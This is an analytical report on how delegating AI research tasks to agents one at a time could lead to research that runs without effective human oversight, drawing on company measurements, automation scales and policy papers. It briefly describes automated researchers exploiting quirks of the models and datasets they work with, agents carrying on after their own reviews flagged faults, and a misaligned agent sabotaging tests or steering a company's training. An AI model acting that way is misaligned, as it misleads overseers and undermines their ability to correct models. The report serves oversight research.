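# How delegating AI research task by task can add up to autonomous AI research

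## What AI research consists of and what it would mean to hand it all over

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems, including research on their safety. Until a few years ago, people did all of it. The companies that build the most capable systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now give a growing part of the work to AI agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own and can work for hours between instructions. Delegating a research task means letting an AI system do what a person did before. Companies tend to delegate one task at a time, because an agent is faster or a researcher is busy, and each choice may be sensible on its own. The question is whether these choices can add up to a research process that runs without people, even though nobody chose that outcome.

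Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief scientist, told the Guardian in December 2025 that letting AI systems train themselves would be "the biggest decision yet" and "the ultimate risk" (quoted in Pistillo, 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). In November 2026, Matteo Pistillo and six co-authors at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, described how a company could reach that point gradually, with no single moment at which someone must decide whether to go ahead (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*). At first, agents only assist people. As the agents grow more numerous and more capable, the tasks that people still do become the slow part of the work, and competition pushes the company to delegate those as well, until no person remains in the loop. Pistillo and his colleagues see a significant chance that a company will in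 this way give control of its research to a misaligned agent (one with goals its developers did not intend) without knowing it.

To tell which description fits a given company, one has to know what there is to hand over.

### The stages, followed through one project

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Adopting a result in the next model should be a fifth stage, since that is where research changes an AI system that people use.

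A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 went through all of these. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) briefly describes it as the first demonstration of Claude, the company's AI model, running an open-ended research project from end to end.

The idea came from people. They asked whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which stands in for a problem that people may face themselves once AI systems are more capable than they are. People also built the scoring rubric. It has a floor, the score of the weak supervisor working alone, and a ceiling, the score of the strong model after training on correct answers. A method of supervision earns the share of the gap that it closes:

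gap recovered = (score under weak supervision − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap. Within this one large idea, the agents themselves came up with many smaller ideas about which methods might work. Other evidence suggests that AI systems have some skill at this. In an early experiment that Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts.

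Designing an experiment means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. The agents designed every experiment in the project. Running them was comparatively easy because the models were small (0.5 and 4 billion parameters, according to the news site The Decoder). Running an experiment at the scale of a frontier model is much harder. Researchers have to spread the work over many machines, watch for signs of failure, and sometimes intervene during the run. There is little data on how well AI systems can help with that.

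At the analysis stage, the agents shared their findings with other agents working in parallel and then revised their hypotheses. They recovered 97% of the gap, while two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they worked 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times what two people work in an ordinary week, and used about $18,000 of computing. The difference is still large, and the problem had no known answer.

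The result did not hold up at the adoption stage, when Anthropic applied the agents' best method to Claude Sonnet 4 using its production training infrastructure. The improvement was not statistically significant, and The Decoder put it at 0.5 points. The method may be better than this test suggests, because the researchers tried only one simple way of evaluating it and Anthropic suspects that the way the production model expresses its preferences contributed to the failure. But the company also acknowledges that its automated researchers tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and datasets they work with. If that explains the failure, part of the 97% reflected those quirks rather than a finding about supervision.

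A second project, in August 2026, used a model closer to a production one. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair the faults in an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its safety training. In 60 hours Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of what Anthropic calls the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, and needed only a little over 2,000 training examples. So work by agents can carry over to a production-grade model, at least where people have defined the fault and how to measure it.

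### The four functions

Pistillo and colleagues divide what a company can delegate into execution, review and decision-making, and they split decision-making into direction-setting and authorization. This division shows who has a say in the work, whereas a list of stages gives only its order. A company can hand any of the four roles to AI while people keep the rest.

Execution is the work of writing research code, generating and filtering training data, and supplying the reward signal that steers a model during training. In the April project, the agents did practically all of it.

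Review means watching what agents do for signs of harmful behaviour and checking whether their goals, plans and results are any good. The April project shows that people can do some of the quality checking in advance. They wrote the rubric before the agents began, and the agents could then run it as often as they liked. The winning method passed it easily, but a different test on a different model exposed the weakness. The agents' own score gave no reason to run that test.

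Pistillo and colleagues define direction-setting as deciding which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run to answer them. By that definition, people and agents shared direction-setting in the April project, because people picked the question and agents picked the experiments. Anthropic describes direction-setting as the only meaningful role a human played, which makes sense only if the term means choosing the problem and the rubric. When a company claims that its people still set the direction of research, it may therefore mean only that they choose the question, while agents decide everything that follows.

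Authorization is the approval of consequential go/no-go decisions, meaning those that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if wrong. Examples from Pistillo and colleagues include starting a costly training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of agents. Small experiments on small models rarely need authorization. In April, it would have been needed only if the method had worked and someone had proposed building it into the next Claude. Pistillo and colleagues write that companies have delegated decision-making least of all, and that people still set the higher-level directions and give the consequential approvals. They expect agents to take on some of both soon.

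### Capability, practice and authority

People who talk of AI "doing AI research" often conflate three claims: that AI could do all the tasks (capability), that it does do them (practice), and that it may act without anyone's approval (authority). Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose separate measurements for each. Tests of AI systems on research tasks provide evidence of capability, surveys of staff and records of how researchers spend their time provide evidence of practice, and lists of what AI systems are permitted to do provide evidence of authority. A company could score high on any one of these and low on the others.

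AI systems are usually shown to be capable of a task before they are used for it in practice. Sonnet 5 came close to matching Anthropic's production training for safe behaviour, which is evidence of what it can do. The result does not establish that Anthropic now trains its models that way, or that Sonnet 5 is allowed to put a model into use.

The reverse case, practice without capability, is easy to find. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test by a team based mainly at Princeton. Researchers with two unpublished papers wrote down their main research questions, and the team gave these to agents along with six days and thousands of dollars for computing. The agents carried out both projects and wrote them up, but the original researchers rejected both papers. According to the team, the agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found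 impressive, then dropped them based on low-quality or synthetic data. When the agents' own automated reviews identified many of the faults that the experts later found, the agents added caveats and carried on. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that the papers were AI-generated and may have preferred their own approach. Even so, the agents did every task between the question and the paper without being able to do the research well, and a company in a hurry could still accept such work.

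Authority can likewise go unused. The same agents were allowed and encouraged to spend their whole budget, but both runs ended with less than half of the money for AI model access spent. An agent can also have authority without competence. Suppose Anthropic had told the April agents that any method recovering more than 90% of the gap could go straight into the training of the next Claude. They would have had full authority over adoption, and the evidence suggests they would have used it to adopt a method with no detectable benefit.

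The hardest case to classify is a company where AI is capable and does all the work while people keep the authority. On paper, such a company has delegated no decisions. But Pistillo and colleagues point out that when agents prepare the options and recommendations, people tend to approve what the agents propose. Their criterion for a complete handoff is that agents have both the capability and the authority to carry out every function without human involvement. Read strictly, a company would never meet this criterion as long as a person had to approve the agents' proposals, even if the approval was a formality.

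### De facto autonomous research

De facto autonomous research is research that runs from question to adopted result with no human step that affects the outcome, even if people formally sign off on it. Whether a human step affects the outcome depends on what would have happened if the person had judged differently, and on whether they were in a position to judge at all. If a reviewer approves ten sound proposals in a row, the record of approvals looks the same whether they read the proposals attentively or not at all.

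The April project fails the definition at several points. A different question or rubric would have produced different research, and without the test on Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic might have kept believing in a method that did nothing for its production model. But agents could take over these steps. They could pick the next question from the open problems the last project left, write the rubric, since they know the data best, and run the production test, with a manager approving a one-page summary at the end. A broad standing instruction from management, such as "make the next model safer", would not restore the human step, because it leaves nearly every choice of question open.

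This could happen in one line of research long before it happened in a whole company. Pistillo and colleagues warn that company-wide averages can hide it, because people may remain slightly involved in most of the work while AI leads every task in one line. Such a line is the first place to look for de facto autonomy, though AI leading every task is not enough to establish it, since people may still supervise in a way that changes the result.

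Recursive self-improvement is different from de facto autonomous research and larger in scope. Anthropic defines it as an AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor. (OpenAI uses the term more loosely and allows that it could occur while people remain involved.) A line of research on filtering training data could run with no effective human step while people designed everything else about the next model. That research would be de facto autonomous but fall far short of a system building its successor. Because Anthropic's definition concerns what a system is capable of, a company could have such a system and still keep people choosing the questions and judging the results.

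*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, which compresses advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. In the loop it describes, better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which produces still better AI systems. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, written r, which captures the balance between the growth of that workforce and the rising difficulty of finding further improvements. After full automation, progress slows if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r equals 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. The central estimates the paper cites, from historical data in three subfields of AI research, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held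 progress back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

Training runs that take three months or more, possible data shortages and tasks that may resist automation could all get in the way. Limited computing power is perhaps the most serious obstacle. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, the limited data available suggest that software advances alone could not produce explosive progress, and Chan, Winter and colleagues regard the evidence on that point as mixed. Research could therefore become fully autonomous but still be limited in speed by computing power. Fist, Khan and colleagues make the same distinction in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI R&D, but much less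 clarity about how far it would accelerate AI capabilities.

A company that waits for signs of recursive self-improvement or of an explosion may thus be watching for the wrong event. Pistillo and colleagues think the risks of handing over research depend on neither and could begin to appear now, because a misaligned agent working on the research could influence how the company trains the next model or sabotage the tests for that model's faults. The April project was itself an attempt to find a way to supervise stronger models. If its method had gone into production without an effective human check, the method's defects would have gone in too, regardless of how fast the research was moving.

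## Recording which research tasks AI does and how independently

A company can delegate dozens of research tasks to AI without anyone keeping a full list. Teams decide separately what to delegate, and a manager who asks how much of the research AI now does will probably get the number that is easiest to produce, such as the share of code that AI wrote. To make an inventory, someone has to list the tasks, choose who will rate them, rate how independently AI does each one, and decide how much each task counts towards a total, and each of these steps can change the answer.

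People inside a company are much better placed than outsiders to record which research tasks AI does and how independently. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that existing benchmarks are not enough to measure the automation of AI R&D. Access to other useful evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to publish.

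### Listing the tasks

A good starting point is Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho. O\*NET is a database that lists the tasks involved in about 1,000 US jobs, and economists use it to estimate how much of each job AI could affect. Its task descriptions are too broad for AI research. The first task it lists for computer and information research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI researcher does.

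Denain, Kwon and Ho therefore drew up their own list of over sixty tasks in six categories. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) lists the categories as choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. Each category has subcategories. "Running", for example, covers monitoring training runs and fixing them when they go wrong, maintaining large clusters of machines, and keeping the systems that serve models to users reliable. Adopting a result has no category of its own, so a company that uses the list should make sure its record has a row for that decision.

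Deciding how finely to divide the work takes judgement. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. Its list is also more detailed for tasks that require research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular way of training a model, because people disagree about such tasks. Separate rows for choosing the question, writing the rubric and choosing the experiments would have removed the ambiguity about "direction-setting" in Anthropic's April project.

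A list of what people do today will also go out of date. Agents may not need to write memos for each other, and if AI systems come to make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, a list of human tasks would miss it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) already describes employees turning to a new kind of work, "meta-work": building tools that show what their agents are doing and monitoring the agents' pipelines. The list needs rows for that work too, since a company could delegate it like any other.

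### The six levels

Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far its researchers think current AI systems automate it. Anthropic uses the same scale and calls the levels AL0 to AL5, for "automation level".

| Level | What AI does | Hypothetical example: watching over a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing, or nothing of value | An engineer watches the graphs and restarts the run after a crash |
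| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing, with no change in how the work gets done or who does it | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that plots the warning signs, and the engineer reads the plots |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | AI searches the logs and finds a faulty machine, and the engineer decides how to restart the run |
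| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | Told to keep the run healthy overnight, an agent finds and fixes faults, and the engineer checks its work in the morning |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | The agent looks after every run, and nobody checks |

Anthropic describes a real case that fits AL4. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little else. In about two hours, Claude found the one debugging setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days. Deciding what a team should build next quarter would get a much lower rating. Anthropic acknowledges that large gaps remain between Claude and skilled people in choosing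 goals, for engineering as well as research. Tasks tend to rate high when someone has stated the goal and success is easy to check.

Epoch AI admits that the ratings are quite subjective. The line between AL4 and AL5 matters most for autonomy. At AL4 a person supervises and approves the AI's work, but the rating is the same whether or not they read it. A company that wants its inventory to detect de facto autonomous research should record, next to each AL4 rating, when a person last changed or rejected the AI's work and why.

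Definitions of AL5 differ as well. Epoch AI's version applies to a single task and allows a little human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at Anthropic's AL5 would identify a problem, work out how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without people. An agent that had looked after training runs alone for months would reach level 5 under Epoch AI's definition but might not under Anthropic's, because a person had once given it the job. A company that reports no work at AL5 under Anthropic's stricter definition could still have tasks that nobody checks.

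### Choosing the weights

To turn the ratings into a single figure, a company has to decide how much each task counts. The usual headline is the share of work that AI leads:

share led by AI = total weight of tasks at AL4 or AL5 / total weight of all tasks

Suppose that a small line of research consists of four tasks:

| Task | Level | Hours the task would take people alone | Hours people now spend |
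|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | AL1 | 10 | 10 |
| Writing the experiment code | AL4 | 60 | 8 |
| Running and monitoring the experiments | AL4 | 20 | 2 |
| Deciding whether to adopt the result | AL2 | 10 | 5 |

The same ratings give different figures for the share of work that AI leads, depending on how tasks are weighted. The share is 50% if every task counts equally, 80% if tasks are weighted by the hours people would need without AI, and 40% if they are weighted by the hours people now spend.

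Weighting tasks by the hours people now spend on them makes a task count for less as AI takes it over, because people then spend less time on it. Weighting by the hours people would have needed avoids this but can give enormous weight to work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. Weighted this way, the fixes count for more than a year's work by three senior researchers setting the direction of research.

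A company that wants to know how much labour AI replaces can reasonably weight tasks by the hours people would have needed. But no total is much use for judging who steers the research. In the example, people keep the two tasks that determine what gets studied and what goes into the next model. Handing over both would raise the share of work led by AI, weighted by those hours, from 80% to 100%, a smaller rise than the one from handing over the coding. It is better to report execution, review, direction-setting and authorization separately for each line of research, since an average can hide a line in which AI leads every task.

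### Anthropic's index and the choice of rater

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures from a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The company built the index by examining records of its internal work, including Slack messages and other documents, and rating the work on the AL scale. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

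The 90% includes the 26%, which is easy to miss in press reports. At least 64% of the work was therefore at AL3, where people direct closely and make the decisions, and less than 10% was at AL2 or below. In August, collaboration was still far more common than AI leadership. But because most of the work was only one level below AL4, the index could rise a lot if many teams each gave their agents slightly broader instructions.

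Work records cover tasks that staff actually handed over, but they capture some human contributions poorly. If two researchers settle on an approach over lunch and one of them types a one-line request to an agent, the record shows that request followed by a great deal of AI work. A rater could easily miss how much the researchers had already decided. Records can also overstate supervision, because a typed "looks good" counts as supervision even if the person who typed it had not checked the work.

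The most serious weakness is that Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. The company acknowledges this problem, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also cites the lack of a standard method as a difficulty. A model that tended to mistake detailed instructions for high-level requests would rate AL3 work as AL4. Rating more records would not cancel out these errors, because they would all run in the same direction. A model may also miss the same faults when rating work as when doing it, and so treat a person's necessary correction as minor.

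The rise since February is somewhat more convincing than the level in August. If the same model rated both months with the same instructions, a strong tendency to overrate should have produced more than 1% in February too, unless there was little AL3 work to overrate then. People could check the August figure by rating a random sample of the records without seeing the model's ratings. Their agreement with the model on AL3 and AL4 would matter more than their overall agreement.

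Human raters can also be unreliable. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the AI R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and the granularity and framing of its questions. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

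Outsiders have less reason to flatter the company or themselves, but they depend on it for access. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a first example of such work. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them, to keep information from other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers therefore cannot fully check the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

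For an internal inventory, it seems best to have two people rate each task, one who does the work and one from another team. When they disagree, the company should keep both ratings, because disagreement about who made the decisions is a sign that nobody is sure.

### Two other inventories

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report from the Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence, describes how a much smaller group built an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The group directed swarms of agents throughout the project, from data processing to deployment. Nine core contributors then rated how autonomously the agents had worked. They rated the agents as more autonomous in experimentation, monitoring and deployment than in designing the architecture and the learning algorithms, which still depended more on human judgement.

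One of the group's architecture choices may help explain the difference. To save memory and time, most of the model's layers are local, using only nearby text, while a few are global, using all of it. In a test, the final prediction error was 1.92 with three local layers for every global layer and 1.93 with five, but training ran slightly faster with five. The group chose five. Agents can run a comparison like this and report the results, but the results alone do not determine how much accuracy to give up for speed.

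The contributors were rating a workflow they had built themselves, so they may have rated it generously. The order of the ratings is probably more reliable than their level, because general enthusiasm for agents would raise all of them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

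Success rates vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run and serve models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, also gives 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and evaluates models. For broader categories between August and October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

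OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may have come from changes in what researchers delegate. The effect could be large. For example, if agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, their average success rate would be 52% when researchers delegated equal numbers of both. It would rise to 68% if researchers delegated four monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, even though the agents had not improved. Measuring success rates on a fixed set of tasks would separate improvement in the agents from changes in delegation.

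A success rate also cannot be converted into an automation level, because the AL scale rates how much people are involved in a task, while OpenAI's figures measure how often an agent finishes without them. The 35% figure for launching training runs could mean that agents handle about a third of launches alone and people do the rest. The average rating for the task would then probably be AL3, which would wrongly suggest that people closely direct every launch. An agent could also succeed at nearly every monitoring task while an engineer still read all of its alerts and decided what to do about them.

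Allowing for those differences, monitoring does well in both inventories, but they appear to disagree about deployment. The ZGCM-1 contributors gave deployment one of their higher ratings, whereas code for serving models has the lowest of OpenAI's published task rates. The most likely reason is that putting a 7-billion-parameter research model into service is far simpler than writing code for systems that serve a large company's products. A company should therefore be cautious about adopting another organisation's rating for a task just because the task has the same name.

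An extra column in the inventory can record what each agent may do without asking, which neither kind of measurement shows. The lists of permissions that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose can fill this column. An agent that launches runs successfully 35% of the time and may launch expensive ones without approval deserves more attention than one that succeeds twice as often but has to ask.

### Why counts of code and agents are a poor substitute

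Counts are much easier to collect than ratings. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. That share could be this high whether engineers specified every change in detail or let agents decide what to change and merged whatever passed the tests, so it doesn't measure how independently Claude worked.

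An increase in code also doesn't bring an equal increase in research. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, included a guess that engineers might become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Models have improved since then, so the guess may now be too low, but the reasoning still holds.

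The number of agents has the same limitation. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August. That count would be the same whether the agents were all testing variations of one person's idea or pursuing thousands of questions that no person chose.

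OpenAI measures its agents' work in agent-workdays, or eight hours of continuous work by an agent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that researchers in October ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent-workdays per person per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. Eight hours spent repeating a failed experiment add as much to this figure as eight hours spent making a discovery. The figure is also hard to compare with the one in OpenAI's September report, which was 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. People do not work every calendar day, so the two figures would differ even if nothing had changed.

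Spending figures mainly show how much researchers value the agents. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September. Asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, staff gave median answers of 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Researchers who still made every important decision themselves could give the same answers.

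Counts help estimate how much work people would have to check. By August, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, and Wilmers and colleagues find that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Closely supervising all the work would now take a large share of employees' time, but these figures don't show whether people have stopped supervising the parts that matter.

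Asking where particular ideas came from helps show who directs the research. OpenAI did this for two of its recent models. Infobae reports that for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers working on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all the core ideas they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the pre-training researchers described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training stages and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

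These recollections come from a limited number of people, who may not remember exactly who suggested what. But they show a kind of influence that an automation level may not reflect. A researcher who thinks of an idea and improves it in conversation with an agent is still leading the work, so the task might rate only AL2 or AL3. If the idea would have failed without the agent's suggestion, though, the agent helped determine what went into the model. An inventory should record such cases in the row for choosing an approach, even when a person makes the final choice.

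## Why each further delegation can be justified on its own

A company that repeats its inventory after six months will probably find that AI does more of the work, as Anthropic did between February and August 2026. This is partly because, as agents speed up most of a project, the tasks people still do take up a larger share of its total time, so handing over the next task looks more worthwhile than handing over the previous one did. Each proposal to delegate another task can also come with a reasonable argument that it is safe.

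### What the last human task costs

Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the gain from speeding up part of a process. Suppose a project takes one unit of time when people do everything. Agents then take over tasks that made up a share p of that time and do them s times faster. The tasks that people keep still take 1 − p, and the delegated tasks now take p / s. Compared with people doing everything, the pace is

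pace = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a project has ten tasks, done one after another, and each takes a person a day and an agent a tenth of a day.

| Tasks delegated | Days per project | Pace | Pace before the latest delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 5.3 |

Each delegation saves the same 0.9 days per project, but later ones increase output more. Over 100 days, the first lets the team finish 11 projects instead of 10, and the last lets it finish 100 instead of 53. A manager who counted only days saved would rate all ten proposals equally. Keeping the last human task reduces output by far the most. That task is likely to be a decision, such as whether to adopt the result, because companies have delegated decision-making least.

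As agents improve, leaving a task to people sacrifices more speed, even if the task itself stays the same. If agents worked 100 times faster than people, delegating the tenth task would raise the pace from about 9 times the all-human pace to 100 times.

The example assumes that agents do each task as well as people and that every task can go faster. Computing limits may make the second assumption false. If one of the ten tasks is a training run that nobody can shorten, delegating the last human task raises the pace only from 3.6 to 5.3. Critics of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, use Amdahl's law to make this kind of argument against it. A company can also shorten a human task without delegating it. In the original example, if better tools cut the last human task from a day to half a day, the pace would rise from 5.3 to 7.1 with a person still doing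 it.

### Where people hold up the work now

At Anthropic, people already seem to be the bottleneck. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports a finding by Wilmers and colleagues that Claude spends around 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law, a session without this waiting would take about a fifth as long.

That is a loose upper limit on what the company could gain. A session can sit open while the employee eats lunch or deals with another agent, and an idle agent costs little. The figure also covers only interactive sessions, not agents that run by themselves. It is better evidence that employees' attention is scarce than that research could go five times faster.

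Other findings from the same study suggest that human attention is scarce. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, agents directed by employees in Anthropic's research organisations worked 19 hours for every human hour, about three times the company-wide ratio. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. One engineer, quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

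Anthropic applies Amdahl's law to its own work. As agents produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can enter the codebase. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

People had missed all of those bugs, so the result is a good reason to add an AI reviewer. It is a much weaker reason to remove the human reviewer, because the test didn't measure how many of the bugs that people catch Claude would miss.

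Choosing what to work on may be the next bottleneck, because Anthropic's employees now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. Anthropic has some evidence on whether Claude could help with this choice. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time in November 2025, when that was the best model, and Claude Mythos Preview's idea 64% of the time in April 2026.

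Anthropic points out that it chose these moments because the researcher's decision left room for improvement. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both rates held generally, more than two thirds of researchers' decisions would have to be of the weaker kind for the models to win most comparisons. Someone who wanted to delegate the choice of experiments could still accurately quote the 64%.

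### Why eight times the code can mean far less than eight times the research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has analysed what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer implies about research. His simplest model treats research as a product of code and everything else that researchers do, such as thinking, reading and discussing results:

research output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

Here a is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, which he considers roughly typical of the estimates people give him. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

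Even that may be too high, because agents may use more lines than people for the same work. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks for which they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold, and the gain in research output to about 2.1-fold. Low-value code would reduce the gain further. Research also needs computing power, and on one estimate that Kwa cites, a 2.8-fold gain for researchers would speed up research overall by only about 1.8 times.

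Kwa thinks coding agents have probably more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, and he considers 2.5 times a reasonable central estimate. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and one thinks he infers too much from a single measure.

His analysis also shows that the ten-task example is too rigid. If research always needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding took half the time, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. Anthropic's code rose eightfold, so its engineers must be using more code for each hour of other work. When one kind of work takes less time, people do more of it, whether or not it is what the research most needs.

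This matters for the next delegation because code is easy to count. Financial Express reports that Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, and found that code output rose sharply after adoption. A manager who mostly sees the code count will conclude that delegating coding was a great success and that the people who review the code and decide what to build are slowing everyone down.

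### The pressure from competitors

A company that wanted to keep humans doing some of its tasks would have to consider what its rivals are doing. In the ten-task example, a company that keeps humans on one more task than its rival works at 91% of the rival's pace at the start and 53% at the end. Caution therefore slows a company much more when it concerns the last human decision than when it concerns a minor task.

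Pistillo and colleagues argue that holding back is most damaging when an early lead could become permanent. They quote an expectation from within the industry that once models help build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". A company that believes this will treat even a few months' delay as dangerous.

Anthropic thinks slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively. But it thinks a pause by one company would achieve much less than a coordinated one and would mainly change who is in front. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A manager can therefore honestly argue that keeping a human step would hurt the company a lot and do little for anyone else.

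That argument assumes that rivals gain from what they delegate, which outsiders can rarely check. Keeping a human step can also save time. In Anthropic's April project, a method with a near-perfect score produced no detectable improvement when tested on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. A rival that skipped such a test would move faster at first, but would then build on a method that did not work.

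### Safety arguments that rely on each other

A careful company would want to know that a delegation is safe as well as fast. Suppose it lets agents write its code, which seems safe because people review every change. A year later, review has become the slow step, so the company lets agents review changes too. This also seems safe, because the engineers understand the code and would notice if something went wrong.

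Each argument may be sound when someone makes it. But the case for delegating coding relies on human review, which the company has now delegated to agents too. The case for delegating review relies on engineers who understand the code, and engineers gain much of that understanding by writing and reading it. Once agents both write and check the code, the assumptions behind both arguments no longer fit the company. This can happen without anyone reasoning badly, because whoever delegated review may not have known that the case for delegating coding depended on it.

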